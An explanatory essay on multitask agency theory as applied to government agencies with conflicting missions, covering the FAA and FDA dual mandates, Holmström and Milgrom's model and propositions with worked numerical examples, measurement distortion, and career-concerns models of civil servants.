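# Multitask agency theory and public agencies with conflicting missions

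## What is a conflict of missions, and why model an agency as an agent?

A public agency has a conflict of missions when the goals it must pursue compete for the same staff, time and decisions. Economists study this situation with multitask agency theory, a family of models in which one party delegates several jobs to another and can observe some of the work better than the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the theory its standard form, with schoolteachers and factory workers as the main examples. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) applied it to civil servants. Political scientists had already studied the problem by observing what agencies do. The best known of them, James Q. Wilson, wrote in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) that a government agency must serve goals chosen by legislatures,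 courts, politicians and interest groups rather than by the agency itself.

### Two agencies with two jobs each

The usual example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flight in the United States. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required it both to promote air commerce and to regulate it for safety. Critics attacked this pairing after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996, according to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* The next month the Transportation Secretary, Federico Peña, asked for a charter with one primary mission, "safety and only safety". A senator who took up the request said in the Congressional Record that the bill would remove the agency's "dual and dueling missions". Congress enacted the change in October under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate".

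The change was smaller than the heading suggested. Before 1996 the FAA's policy section called for regulating air commerce in the way that best promotes "its development and safety". Congress struck the words about development and put a new item at the top of the list, making safety and security the highest priorities. But two items further down, the U.S. Code still requires the Administrator to treat "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" as being in the public interest. The House also wanted to strike the promotion language from the separate section that sets out the Administrator's duty, while the Senate preferred to add a reference to safety. The Senate's wording was adopted, so the Administrator still "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". Congress has since added to the agency's promotional role. In 2003 it told the agency to encourage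 new capacity at congested airports, and in 2024 it required a strategic plan that includes a method for helping American aerospace companies export.

The negotiators who settled the 1996 text wrote in their conference report for the U.S. Congress that they did not intend any change in the FAA's organization or functions, and that they meant to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict. The FAA's dual mandate used to be unranked and now puts safety first, so the common statement that the agency "used to have a dual mandate" is imprecise.

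The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two duties that conflict in a different way. Under the U.S. Code, it must review clinical research "promptly and efficiently" and act on new products in a timely manner, but also ensure that drugs are safe and effective. Congress wrote both duties into the agency's mission in 1997, and the FDA's mission page, *What We Do*, lists both protecting public health and "helping to speed innovations". The 1997 law also required a plan for meeting the agency's obligations and an annual report with detailed statistics on its performance. The plan had to cover inspections and the monitoring of products already on sale, but only two of its objectives had dates, and both were about speed: a system for meeting review deadlines by July 1999 and an end to the backlog of applications by January 2000.

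The legal scholar Eric Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that every federal agency has this problem to some degree, because Congress gives all of them certain goals in addition to their own missions, such as considering environmental effects, cutting paperwork, answering requests for information, and sparing small businesses. Ranking the goals only partly solves the problem. The National Park Service must put conservation ahead of facilities for visitors, but its managers still have to decide how many parking lots are too many. Likewise, an FAA official who knows that safety comes first must still decide how many engineers to move from certifying new aircraft to inspecting old ones.

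### The vocabulary

A *principal* delegates work to an *agent*. Congress is a principal and the FAA is its agent. Within the FAA, the Administrator is a principal and an aircraft inspector is an agent. According to Biber, principals delegate because they lack the time, expertise or other resources to do the work themselves. But delegation involves *hidden effort*, the part of the agent's work that the principal cannot observe at a reasonable cost. A supervisor can count the maintenance logs an inspector has signed, but cannot easily tell how carefully the inspector read them.

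The signed logs are an *output*, something staff visibly do. The *outcome* is the effect on the world, in this case the crashes prevented. *Incentive strength* is how much the agent's reward changes when measured performance changes. It is zero for an inspector on a flat salary and high for a salesperson on commission.

Two tasks are *substitutes* if more effort on one makes the other harder to perform. For example, an engineer who spends the week certifying a new jet has no time that week to audit the old fleet. Tasks are *complements* if more effort on one makes the other easier, as when investigating accidents teaches the engineer what to look for in a new design. Missions conflict only to the extent that their tasks are substitutes. If all the tasks were complements, telling an agency to do five things would be no worse than telling it to do one.

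Treating an agency as an agent is a deliberate simplification. It is appealing because it reduces a messy institution to two problems: the agent's incentives differ from the principal's, and the principal lacks information. But it leaves out that an agency is thousands of people with several masters. Biber acknowledges that the President and the public are principals too, but treats Congress as the only one to keep the analysis manageable. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, Wilson criticized theorists who explained regulators' behavior as rational, self-interested budget-maximizing. This disagreement matters because a model of rewards is reliable only to the extent that officials respond to them.

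### How an agency differs from a firm

Tirole starts from the premise that government agencies and private companies differ in degree, not in kind. The same theory should therefore cover both, provided it accounts for four problems that are worse in government.

The most obvious is the number of goals. Shareholders want profit, near enough, and earnings and share prices track it. An agency's mandate has many dimensions, often because governments step in exactly where profit-seeking alone would give a bad result. Tirole is careful to add that having many goals does no harm in itself. If someone could write down a formula with an explicit weight on each goal, and measure them all, rewarding officials by that formula would be as workable as rewarding managers by profit. But some goals resist measurement. (Who could put a reliable number on the State Department's success in promoting the "long-range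 security and well-being of the United States"?)

Usually nobody has agreed on how much weight each mission should get. Tirole's example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which must curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if one could measure both the pollution and the cost, a reward scheme would still have to specify how much cost a given reduction in pollution justifies. That depends on the available technology, unemployment, and even atmospheric conditions. Nobody can write all of that into a scheme in advance, so better data would not solve the problem.

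Agencies also lack peers. General Motors' owners can compare its results with Ford's to judge whether a bad year reflects poor management or a slump in the whole car market. The Internal Revenue Service has no domestic rival, so it can be compared as a whole only with tax authorities abroad. The difference is again one of degree, because a supervisor can compare tax collectors with each other, and public hospitals and schools often have private competitors.

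Finally, the principals disagree. A company's investors share a stable aim, whereas citizens want different things from an agency. The balance among those demands shifts at elections, so the next government may not see today's long-term incentives as legitimate. The agency's "owners" are also more scattered than any company's shareholders. Congressional oversight committees work somewhat like boards of directors but have incentives of their own, and voters who replace a government may be expressing a change in preferences rather than a judgment of performance. Tirole admits he has little to say about this last point, and notes that formal monitoring is often more developed for agencies than for firms.

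Tirole concludes that formal incentives in government ought to be weak, and observes that they are. A tax collector rewarded for revenue will harass taxpayers, and a postal service pushed to cut costs without slowing delivery will lose more letters. Anyone who thinks that measurement distorts what agencies do must then explain how it does so when officials' pay hardly depends on measured results. Part of Biber's answer is that principals have other tools. Congress can summon agency heads to unpleasant hearings, cut or raise budgets, and widen or narrow an agency's jurisdiction, and the President can block its initiatives and remove political appointees. These tools are imprecise, and they use up the principal's time, which delegation was supposed to save. The other part is that officials care about their future careers, a motive that Tirole thinks is at least as pervasive in government as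 in business.

### Neither capture nor slack

People who see an agency neglect one of its missions tend to blame either *capture* or *slack*. Capture means that officials serve the industry they are meant to control. In Tirole's formal model of capture, officials know more than their principals do, and they slant or withhold their reports to favor an interest group. Slack means that officials take it easy or follow their own preferences because oversight is loose.

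The multitask problem can arise without capture or slack. Suppose an aviation regulator certifies new aircraft on schedule but falls behind on inspections. The cause could be capture, with officials favoring the manufacturers, or slack, with officials not working very hard. In the multitask account, the officials may be honest and exhausted. They put their time into certification because the legislature asks every quarter how many certificates they issued, while nobody can tell it how many accidents the inspections prevented.

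Capture, slack and multitask problems can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. To counter capture, one might restrict officials' later jobs in the industry or give other groups a way into the proceedings. According to The Regulatory Review, Wilson read the case studies of regulators as evidence that capture was not inevitable, and credited the courts with making it easier for all kinds of interests to intervene. The natural remedy for slack is more pressure for results, but in the multitask case this can make things worse, because the pressure will fall on whatever results the principal can see.

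Biber argues that the distortion can arise even if the agency has the same goals as Congress. The reason, given in a footnote, is that Congress does not know that the agency shares its goals. If it were certain, it would have no need to monitor officials and could reward them fully on every goal. Because it is unsure, it sets up a system of measurement and reward to guard against officials who might not care, and those who do care are subject to the same system. When an office's budget depends on the number of certificates it issues, even officials who care about safety as much as Congress does will attend to certificates, if only to stay funded.

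Holmström and Milgrom's model supports this, with a qualification. When principal and agent have the same objective, the principal can get the best possible result with no performance pay. The distortion comes from the reward scheme, not from the existence of several tasks, so a principal who trusted the agent could drop the scheme. Officials who wanted only what Congress wants would also ignore a reward for certificates, unless they needed the money to do the rest of the job. Biber's argument works if officials with "the same goals" want the same policy results but also want something else, such as a bigger budget or a quieter hearing. That describes most people, so the argument still holds, but the distortion should shrink as officials care more about the neglected goal and less about the reward.

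### Kerr's folly, and the claim to be tested

The idea predates its mathematical treatment. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) collected examples of organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. In universities, for example, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for publishing. Teaching prizes are few and bring little money, and punishments for bad teaching are rare. Other universities are also more impressed by publications than by a teaching record, which is "harder to document and quantify". A rational professor therefore concentrates on research, to the students' detriment.

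In another of Kerr's cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained loudly while overpaid ones generally kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same company offered a 5 percent raise for outstanding work and 4 percent for more or less ordinary work, but took away the whole raise after three absences in six months. This gave staff a very strong incentive to attend but a very weak one to perform well, so the company got attendance rather than performance.

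Kerr offered these as illustrations, so they don show how often reward systems work well. Still, two of the four causes Kerr proposed, a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much weight on highly visible behavior, are forms of the multitask problem. A third, hypocrisy, is a reminder that rewarders sometimes get exactly what they wanted, whatever they say officially. A legislature that praises safety but funds growth, for example, may not have a measurement problem.

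Holmström and Milgrom modeled an employer who foresees that rewarding measurable work will draw effort away from other work, and who weakens the rewards to avoid this. Biber, writing for lawyers, used their work and later research building on it to predict that government agencies will systematically overperform on goals that are easy to measure and underperform on conflicting goals that are hard to measure. Biber's main example is the Forest Service, which has been accused of favoring timber over conservation. In its popular form, the prediction is simply that agencies favor the easily measured goal.

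This slogan is the claim to be tested, but it omits two conditions that Biber states. The goals have to conflict, in the sense that the tasks are substitutes, and the agent's rewards have to depend on the measurements. Applying the slogan also requires knowing which goal is easier to measure, which is hard to determine for the FDA. Days of review are easy to count, which suggests that the agency should favor speed over safety. But a drug that injures patients after approval makes the news, while the harm to patients from a good drug's late approval mostly goes unrecognized, even by those patients, which suggests the opposite. Kerr noticed the same asymmetry among doctors, who would rather treat a healthy person than send a sick one home because the second mistake is more visible.

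## Why does rewarding measured work draw effort from unmeasured work?

The slogan leaves out two conditions, that tasks compete for effort and that rewards depend on the measurements. Both follow from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, which can be solved by hand. The model also implies that the best reward for useful work may be none, even when the principal can measure that work perfectly.

### From one task to several

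Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, starts from a worker with a single task. The worker chooses how much effort to make, and the employer sees only a performance figure, which is effort plus luck. Pay is a fixed salary plus *a* dollars for each unit of measured performance, so *a* is the incentive strength. A higher *a* brings more effort, but it also brings more luck into the worker's pay. Most people dislike that, so the employer must pay them extra to accept it. If a unit of effort is worth one dollar to the employer, the best reward is

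a = 1 / (1 + r·s²·C″)

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk, s² is the variance of the noise, or luck, in the measure, and C″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises as the worker does more. The best reward rate always lies between zero and one, and it is lower when the measure is noisier or the worker is more averse to risk.

This version cannot explain why so many people work for a fixed wage even when part of their work is easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom tried to explain this by giving the agent more than one task.

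Take an engineer at an aviation regulator who certifies new aircraft and inspects old ones. The model has these parts:

- The engineer chooses an effort for each task, t₁ for certification and t₂ for inspection. With n tasks this is a list of n numbers, the *effort vector*.
- The efforts have a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), which covers fatigue, boredom and whatever else the engineer could have done with the time, all expressed in money.
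- They bring the principal a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The principal need not be able to observe it. Congress can value the prevention of crashes without knowing how many the engineer prevented.
- They also produce signals, each equal to the effort on a task plus noise. A task that nobody can measure is one whose signal has infinite noise.
- Pay is a salary plus a reward for each signal.

The engineer values this pay at its average amount, minus the cost of effort, minus a *risk premium* of ½·r·s²·a² if there is one rewarded signal. The principal gets the benefit minus the average pay. Add the two together and the pay cancels out, because it only moves money from one party to the other. What remains is the joint surplus:

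B − C − ½·r·s²·a²

The best contract makes this as large as possible, given that the engineer will choose the efforts that suit the engineer.

Holmström uses the example of a salesperson with a monthly target to explain why pay should rise in a straight line with performance. A salesperson who has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, will delay sales until next month to get a head start on the next bonus. A constant commission rate removes that incentive. Holmström and Milgrom had earlier proved that straight-line pay is optimal for an agent who adjusts effort continuously while watching the results come in, under particular assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk and how the noise accumulates. They thought the result suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and acknowledged that they were applying it more broadly. Using it for a government agency takes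 it even further from the conditions it was meant for.

### The engineer's choice

The engineer keeps adding effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it pays. In symbols, aᵢ = Cᵢ for every task i that gets any effort, where Cᵢ is the *marginal cost*, the personal cost of one more unit of effort on that task. If the principal can measure only certification, inspection pays nothing, and the two conditions are

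C₁ = a and C₂ = 0

The second condition, that the last unit of inspection has zero marginal cost, can hold if the engineer would rather do some inspecting than sit idle. The marginal cost is then negative at first, rises as the engineer does more, and reaches zero at the point where further inspection becomes a burden. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, points out that if even the smallest effort on the unmeasured task is a burden, the agent will make none, and no reward for the other task will change that unless the tasks are complements.

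Economists had mostly ignored such unpaid effort because it makes no difference when a worker has only one task. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), its background paper for the prize that Holmström shared that year, mentions in a footnote that a worker may prefer some effort to complete idleness. A worker with one task never chooses less than that amount, so the analysis can start from there. But when there is a second, unmeasured task, it gets only unpaid effort, and rewarding the measured task can eliminate that effort.

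Rewarding measured work draws effort from unmeasured work when the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that a unit of effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other by a positive amount, C₁₂. When *a* goes up, the engineer certifies more. Each inspection then comes at the end of a longer day and is more of a burden, so the engineer stops inspecting sooner, even though the engineer's honesty and opinion of inspection have not changed.

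### The best reward when only one task is measured

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal costs of certification and inspection rise with effort on that same task. If a slightly higher reward brings one more unit of certification, the marginal cost of inspection rises by C₁₂ and has to return to zero. Each unit of inspection the engineer gives up lowers it by C₂₂, so the engineer gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units, a ratio we call the displacement rate.

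The extra certification also raises the marginal cost of certification by C₁₁, and the reduction in inspection lowers it by C₁₂²/C₂₂. Since the reward must equal that marginal cost, the principal has to raise *a* by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to get the extra unit.

Is it worth it? Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the principal of one more unit of each task. The extra certification brings in B₁, but the lost inspection takes away B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. The engineer's own cost goes up by *a*. (Dropping a little inspection saves the engineer nothing, because its marginal cost was zero.) And the risk premium goes up by r·s²·a for each unit of increase in *a*. At the best reward the gains and the costs balance:

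B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − a = r·s²·a·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for *a* gives the formula that Holmström and Milgrom published:

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator is the old trade-off between incentives and risk. The new part is the numerator, which is the value of certification minus the value of the inspection it displaces. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task version. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtracted term becomes an addition, and the principal should reward certification more strongly than its own value would suggest because inspection benefits as well.

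Whether the tasks compete depends only on the engineer's costs, because the interaction term in the formula comes from C. Safety and growth may complement each other in B, the benefit to Congress, since a safe airline industry may attract more passengers, but the engineer still has the same number of hours to divide between them.

The numerator can also be negative. This happens when the displaced inspection is worth more than the certification that replaces it, and the formula then gives a penalty for certification, even though certification is useful. But an engineer can usually make measured output look smaller without losing anything, for example by leaving a finished file in a drawer. A penalty would then reduce the count without producing any more inspection, so the principal should set the reward to zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

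### A numerical example

Suppose the engineer's cost is

C = t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 + t₁·t₂/2 − t₁ − t₂

The last two terms make the first units of each task pleasant. The middle term makes the tasks substitutes. Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is ½, so each extra unit of certification displaces half a unit of inspection. Let certification be worth B₁ = 1 per unit, and let r·s² = 1. The engineer's two conditions become t₁ + t₂/2 − 1 = a and t₂ + t₁/2 − 1 = 0, which give

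t₁ = 0.67 + 1.33a and t₂ = 0.67 − 0.67a

On a fixed salary, the engineer splits effort evenly between certification and inspection. If the principal pays the full value of certification (a = 1), the engineer does three times as much certifying and no inspecting. The table also shows the joint surplus for a principal who values the two tasks equally and for one who values inspection twice as much as certification.

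| Reward *a* | Certification | Inspection | Surplus if B₂ = 1 | Surplus if B₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

When the tasks are equally valuable, the formula gives a best reward of (1 − ½)/1.75, or 0.29. A reward of that size is only slightly better than none, and the full reward is much worse than none. When inspection is worth twice as much as certification, the best reward is exactly zero. Each added unit of certification displaces half a unit of inspection, which is now worth the same amount, so the principal gets a benefit of 2 whatever the reward. The reward only tires the engineer and makes the engineer's income less certain.

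Removing all the noise from the measure of certification, with B₂ still at 1, raises the best reward only to 0.5, whereas it would be 1 if certification were the engineer's only job. The effect of the reward on inspection depends on the cost function. If the interaction term changes sign, so that the tasks are complements, the best reward with the original noise is 0.86, and paying it increases inspection from 2 to 2.57.

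In most real jobs, the principal has some indicator of the harder-to-measure task, but a poor one. In Holmström's example, a firm can count a salesperson's sales exactly but can judge their effect on its reputation only from customer feedback, which overrepresents the unhappy. The principal can encourage the harder-to-measure task by paying for the poor indicator anyway, or by paying less for the easily measured task so that the agent gives up less by spending time on the other. In the extreme case where the agent finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, and both tasks are essential, the two rewards must be equal, or the agent will put every hour into the better-paid task. Both rewards must then be weak, because one of them depends on a bad measure. Holmström summarized this as "Don't incentivize competing tasks" in a talk that MIT Sloan covered.

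### Proposition 1: when a fixed wage is best

The most quoted result in Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper concerns a job that is worthless without a certain unmeasured task. Their example is a home remodeling contractor. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time. Courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail are much harder to write into a contract, but a kitchen installed by a contractor who showed none of them may not be worth having.

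Let t₁ be effort on finishing promptly and t₂ effort on the unmeasured qualities. The proposition needs three assumptions. First, the contractor's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Second, the contractor will do some work without being paid by results: the cost falls until the total reaches some positive amount T, and rises after that. Third, the job has no value if t₂ is zero, however large t₁ is. The proposition is that the best contract then pays a fixed wage and no bonus for promptness, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

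The proof compares a fixed wage with the two alternatives. On a fixed wage, the contractor works T hours and does not care how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. The job then has a positive value V, and the surplus is V − C(T).

Even a small bonus for promptness leads the contractor to put every hour into promptness, because an hour on quality is just as tiring and earns nothing. With t₂ at zero the job is worthless, so the surplus is zero minus the cost of the hours worked and any risk premium. That cost is at least C(T), because cost is lowest at T, so the surplus is at most −C(T), which is less than V − C(T).

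A penalty for promptness is also worse than a fixed wage. The contractor would spend no time on promptness and at most T hours on quality. The homeowner could have asked for T hours of quality on a fixed wage, without making the contractor's income depend on luck. So the best bonus is zero.

The proof requires V to be positive, which holds only because the contractor will work T hours for a flat fee. If even the first hour were a burden, a fixed wage would buy no work and a bonus would buy only worthless promptness. The fixed wage would then be best only because it wastes the least. The argument for flat pay therefore applies only to people who will do a reasonable amount of work anyway. The proof also makes the strong assumption that a contractor who is indifferent between tasks will do what the homeowner prefers. If contractors slightly prefer finishing early to being careful, a fixed wage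 alone will not protect quality either.

Holmström and Milgrom thought the proposition explained a real pattern. Home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, which lets buyers specify and check its quality. In a footnote, they concede that it could also plausibly be because homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline unworkable. They also note that piece rates, which pay workers per item, are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms that use them often check quality carefully.

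### Proposition 2: who owns the results

Some people do work for very strong rewards without neglecting their unmeasured work. In Proposition 2, the explanation is ownership. Suppose an agent produces output, which the principal can measure, and also looks after an asset, such as a machine or customers' goodwill, whose change in value nobody can measure. If the principal owns the asset and wants both jobs done, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because rewarding output would draw effort away from the asset. If the agent owns the asset, the agent already has a strong motive to look after it and may even be too careful with it. The principal should then reward output strongly so that the agent doesn't neglect it. Ownership exposes the agent to more risk, so employment, in which the principal owns the asset, is better when agents are more risk-averse or when output and asset values vary more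 by chance.

Fast-food chains offer a nearly natural comparison because they run some outlets themselves and franchise others that are otherwise very similar. According to Holmström and Milgrom, franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest. Managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Similarly, research on sales forces in the electronics industry found that companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure.

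A public official is always in the employee's position in this comparison, because an inspector, for example, cannot buy a share in aviation safety. Proposition 2 therefore gives a reason for weak rewards in government even if officials are not lazy and legislatures are careful about incentives.

### Propositions 3 and 4: the case for rigid rules

A principal who cannot use strong rewards can still forbid some activities. Holmström and Milgrom's Propositions 3 and 4 deal with an agent who has one official task and various private ones, such as personal phone calls, that benefit only the agent. The principal can ban a private task completely but cannot ration it. Holmström and Milgrom thought this was why many offices prohibit personal calls during working hours, since a limit of 2 percent of the day would be much harder to enforce.

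Suppose the engineer would like to study for a pilot's license at the office. Each hour of official work is worth 1 to the principal, and *t* hours of study are worth 1.5*t* − *t*²/2 to the engineer. The engineer studies until the value of another hour of study, 1.5 − *t*, falls to *a*, the pay for an hour of official work.

With a strong reward of 0.8 for official work, the engineer studies for 0.7 hours, which is worth 0.81 to the engineer and displaces 0.70 of official work. The principal should allow it, because permission to study is a form of pay worth more than the work it displaces. With a weak reward of 0.2, the engineer studies for 1.3 hours, which is worth about 1.1 but displaces 1.3 of official work, so the principal should ban it. The private activity is the same in both cases, but the engineer does more of it when the reward for official work is weak.

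In the general case, covered by Proposition 3, the principal should allow a private task only if its average value per hour, over the time the agent would choose to spend on it, is greater than the value of an hour of official work. The principal should allow more private tasks when the reward for official work is stronger. A task is banned because it would attract too much time, which may have little to do with how valuable it is. In the paper's example, the principal bans the more valuable of two private tasks because the agent would spend too long on it.

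Proposition 4 returns to measurement. When official performance is measured with more noise, the best reward is weaker, and by Proposition 3 the principal should then ban more activities. If the noise is bad enough, the principal should ban some activities that would be worth allowing if performance were perfectly observable. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the rigid rules of bureaucracy are "an optimal response to difficulties in measuring and rewarding performance". Holmström later made the stronger claim that such rules are first of all part of the solution to an incentive problem, and that people mistake them for an organizational disease.

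The propositions don't fully support that conclusion. They justify stopping officials from doing other things on work time, and they suggest why salespeople on commission have more freedom than clerks on a salary. But much of what people dislike about bureaucracy is rules about *how* to do the official task, such as which form to fill in before grounding an aircraft, and the model doesn't include such rules. A required form also gives a supervisor something to count. If the supervisor starts rewarding complete forms, officials will again shift effort away from unmeasured work.

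### Noise and distortion

So far, this section has treated a bad measure as a noisy one. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied measures that differ from the principal's objective. Paying an agent based on such a measure does not generally produce the best outcome, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. How well the contract works depends on how closely the measure is related to the objective.

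Holmström gives a simple version, adapted here to aircraft inspection. Let e₁ be effort spent examining aircraft and e₂ effort spent making the paperwork look as if someone had. The principal values only e₁, but the measure, a count of signed logs, is e₁ + e₂, with no noise. Suppose each kind of effort costs the inspector, in money terms, half its square. An inspector who is paid *a* per log will put *a* into each kind. At a = 1, both efforts are 1. The examinations are worth 1 and the two efforts together cost 1, so the surplus is zero. The best reward is a = ½, which yields a surplus of ¼. If the principal could order e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, the surplus would be ½.

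For example, the bank Wells Fargo measured branch managers' sales daily and kept raising the targets, until some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. According to figures Holmström cites, the fake accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

Noise and distortion are closely related mathematically, and both are reasons to weaken the reward. Holmström and Milgrom note that Baker's analysis fits inside their model, and that one can choose the costs of manipulation so that the best reward is exactly the same as with noise. In practice, a principal can reduce noise by collecting more data, for example by averaging over five years or comparing fifty inspectors, but more data does not reduce distortion. Counting signed logs over five years measures signatures very precisely but still doesn't show how well the inspections were done.

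"Easy to measure" is therefore ambiguous. Fatal crashes are easy to count and close to what the public cares about, but they are so rare that one year's figure is a very poor measure of an inspector's work. Signed logs are plentiful and hardly affected by luck, but they can be worthless. Holmström observes that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, and warns that these often cover only part of the job and should carry only a weak reward. The same warning would apply to officials who ask to be judged on the number of certificates they issue.

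### What to expect if principals understand the problem

In this model, measuring a task does not by itself reduce effort on the others. When *a* is zero in the example, the engineer does 0.67 of each task, whether or not anyone counts certificates. Effort shifts away from unmeasured work when something the engineer wants depends on the count, and the stronger that dependence, the more effort shifts.

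The easily measured goal displaces the other completely only if the principal also sets the reward too high. The employer in the 1991 model is far-sighted and offers a weaker reward the more it values the unmeasured task, down to no reward at all. If legislatures and agency heads behaved this way, we would see a lot of flat pay and little severe neglect. The model leaves several possible explanations for severe neglect where it does occur. The principal may not have foreseen the effect, may not care much about the neglected task, or may be one of several principals and unable to stop the others from rewarding what they can count.

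Mild neglect, by contrast, can be part of the best available arrangement. In the example with equally valuable tasks, the best reward cuts inspection from 0.67 to 0.48, and the principal is right to accept that loss. Weak rewards also reduce effort. An engineer on a fixed salary puts 0.67 into each task, half of the 1.33 the principal would choose if it could dictate both. If an agency's inspections fall after it begins rewarding certification, that is evidence of displacement, but it does not by itself show that the reward was a mistake.

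The evidence for the model's account of noise is mixed. Acemoglu cites work by the economist Canice Prendergast, who found little association across jobs between how noisy the work is and what kind of contract people have. Holmström replies that the risk in Prendergast's model comes from changing circumstances, which make it valuable to let the agent respond, and not from measurement error. The distinction is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since a researcher has to know which kind of risk a job involves. The evidence casts less doubt on the numerator of the formula, which covers displacement and does not depend on noise in the measured task.

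The 1991 model is also static. Agents always face the same tasks and never learn which are difficult, a limitation Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) presents what its author believes is the first dynamic version, in which an investor can pay an entrepreneur for success but cannot see what the entrepreneur is working on. The basic 1991 model also assumes that one person does all the tasks, but Holmström and Milgrom relaxed this assumption in later propositions about dividing tasks between people.

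The theory fits government least well in its treatment of rewards. Few officials earn a commission, so the *a* in the formula has to stand for pressure from budgets, hearings and career prospects. That looser pressure may be enough to draw effort from unmeasured work. In discussing the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Holmström suggests that the company's exploration arm was pushed hard for measurable results, "implicitly or explicitly", at the expense of safety. People in a hurry see almost no harm in slightly delaying repairs to a backup system, and officials on fixed salaries can face the same time pressure.

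## What changes when the reward is a career instead of a bonus?

Officials on fixed salaries still want better jobs. The engineer who certifies and inspects aircraft may hope to run a division or move to a manufacturer, and both depend on others thinking the engineer is capable. Economists call this motive *career concerns*, and Tirole thinks it is perhaps the main one for civil servants and politicians.

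Nobody controls how much a career rewards performance the way a principal controls a bonus. In the pay model, a principal who saw that rewarding certification was hurting inspection could lower the reward. Career rewards depend on reputation, which is what superiors, voters and future employers conclude from the evidence, whether or not their conclusions are good for the agency.

### Working to look able

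The standard model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first circulated in 1982. The model has no performance pay, but an "implicit contract" links today's performance to future wages. According to Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (2004), Holmström was answering Eugene Fama's 1980 claim that firms do not need incentive contracts because managers are already disciplined by concern for their careers. Holmström showed that career concerns do discipline managers, but generally too weakly.

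Tirole's stripped-down version has two periods, today and tomorrow:

- Today's performance is ability plus effort, x = θ + e. Everyone sees x.
- Nobody knows θ, not even the engineer, but everyone agrees on its average.
- Effort has a personal cost g(e), and only the engineer sees how much effort there was.
- Today's wage is fixed. Tomorrow's wage equals the ability that employers infer from x.
- A dollar tomorrow is worth *d* dollars today, where *d* is the discount factor.

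Suppose employers expect effort ê. They subtract it from the performance they see and credit the rest to ability, so their estimate is θ + e − ê. Each extra unit of effort raises the estimate by one unit, which is worth *d* to the engineer. The engineer therefore works until the marginal cost of effort equals the discount factor:

g′(e) = d

If the cost of effort is e²/2 and *d* is 0.9, the engineer's effort is 0.9. The ideal level is 1, because a unit of effort produces one unit of output. The engineer falls short only because they discount future rewards.

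Employers expect effort of 0.9 and subtract it from the engineer's output, so they estimate ability correctly. But the engineer can't stop making the effort, because employers would mistake a lazy year for a lack of talent. Acemoglu notes that economists call such models "signal jamming".

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give the condition when performance also includes luck. If ability has variance *v* and luck has variance s², then

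g′(e) = d·v/(v + s²)

When the two variances are equal, effort falls by half, to 0.45. Noise reduces effort here because observers give the engineer less credit for a good year, whereas in the pay model it did so because the principal chose a weaker reward to spare the agent risk. The formula also implies that officials whose ability is well known have little reason to work hard, since *v* is close to zero and a good year would barely change observers' opinion of them.

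Tirole draws four conditions from the model. The people who control an official's future must be able to see the performance, and it must indicate ability in later jobs. The official must care about the future, and making a good impression must not be too hard. Inspection can easily fail the first condition because people can't see the crashes it prevents.

### When ability shows only in work that someone does

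If a model adds ability to effort, it implies that a talented engineer who does nothing still produces more than a mediocre one who does nothing, which is often implausible. Tirole's example is a Justice Department lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible and ignores whether the choice of cases makes economic sense. An economist who studied those cases would learn little about the lawyer's talent for economic reasoning, because the lawyer never used it.

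To capture this, Tirole multiplies the two, so that x = θe. The model now has two *equilibria*, situations in which the official's effort and the observers' expectations confirm each other.

In the first, observers expect no effort. They conclude that performance carries no information about ability, and tomorrow's wage is the average whatever happens. Effort would then be a cost with no return, so the engineer makes none. (A little luck in the measure makes this airtight, because observers will put a surprisingly good result down to chance.)

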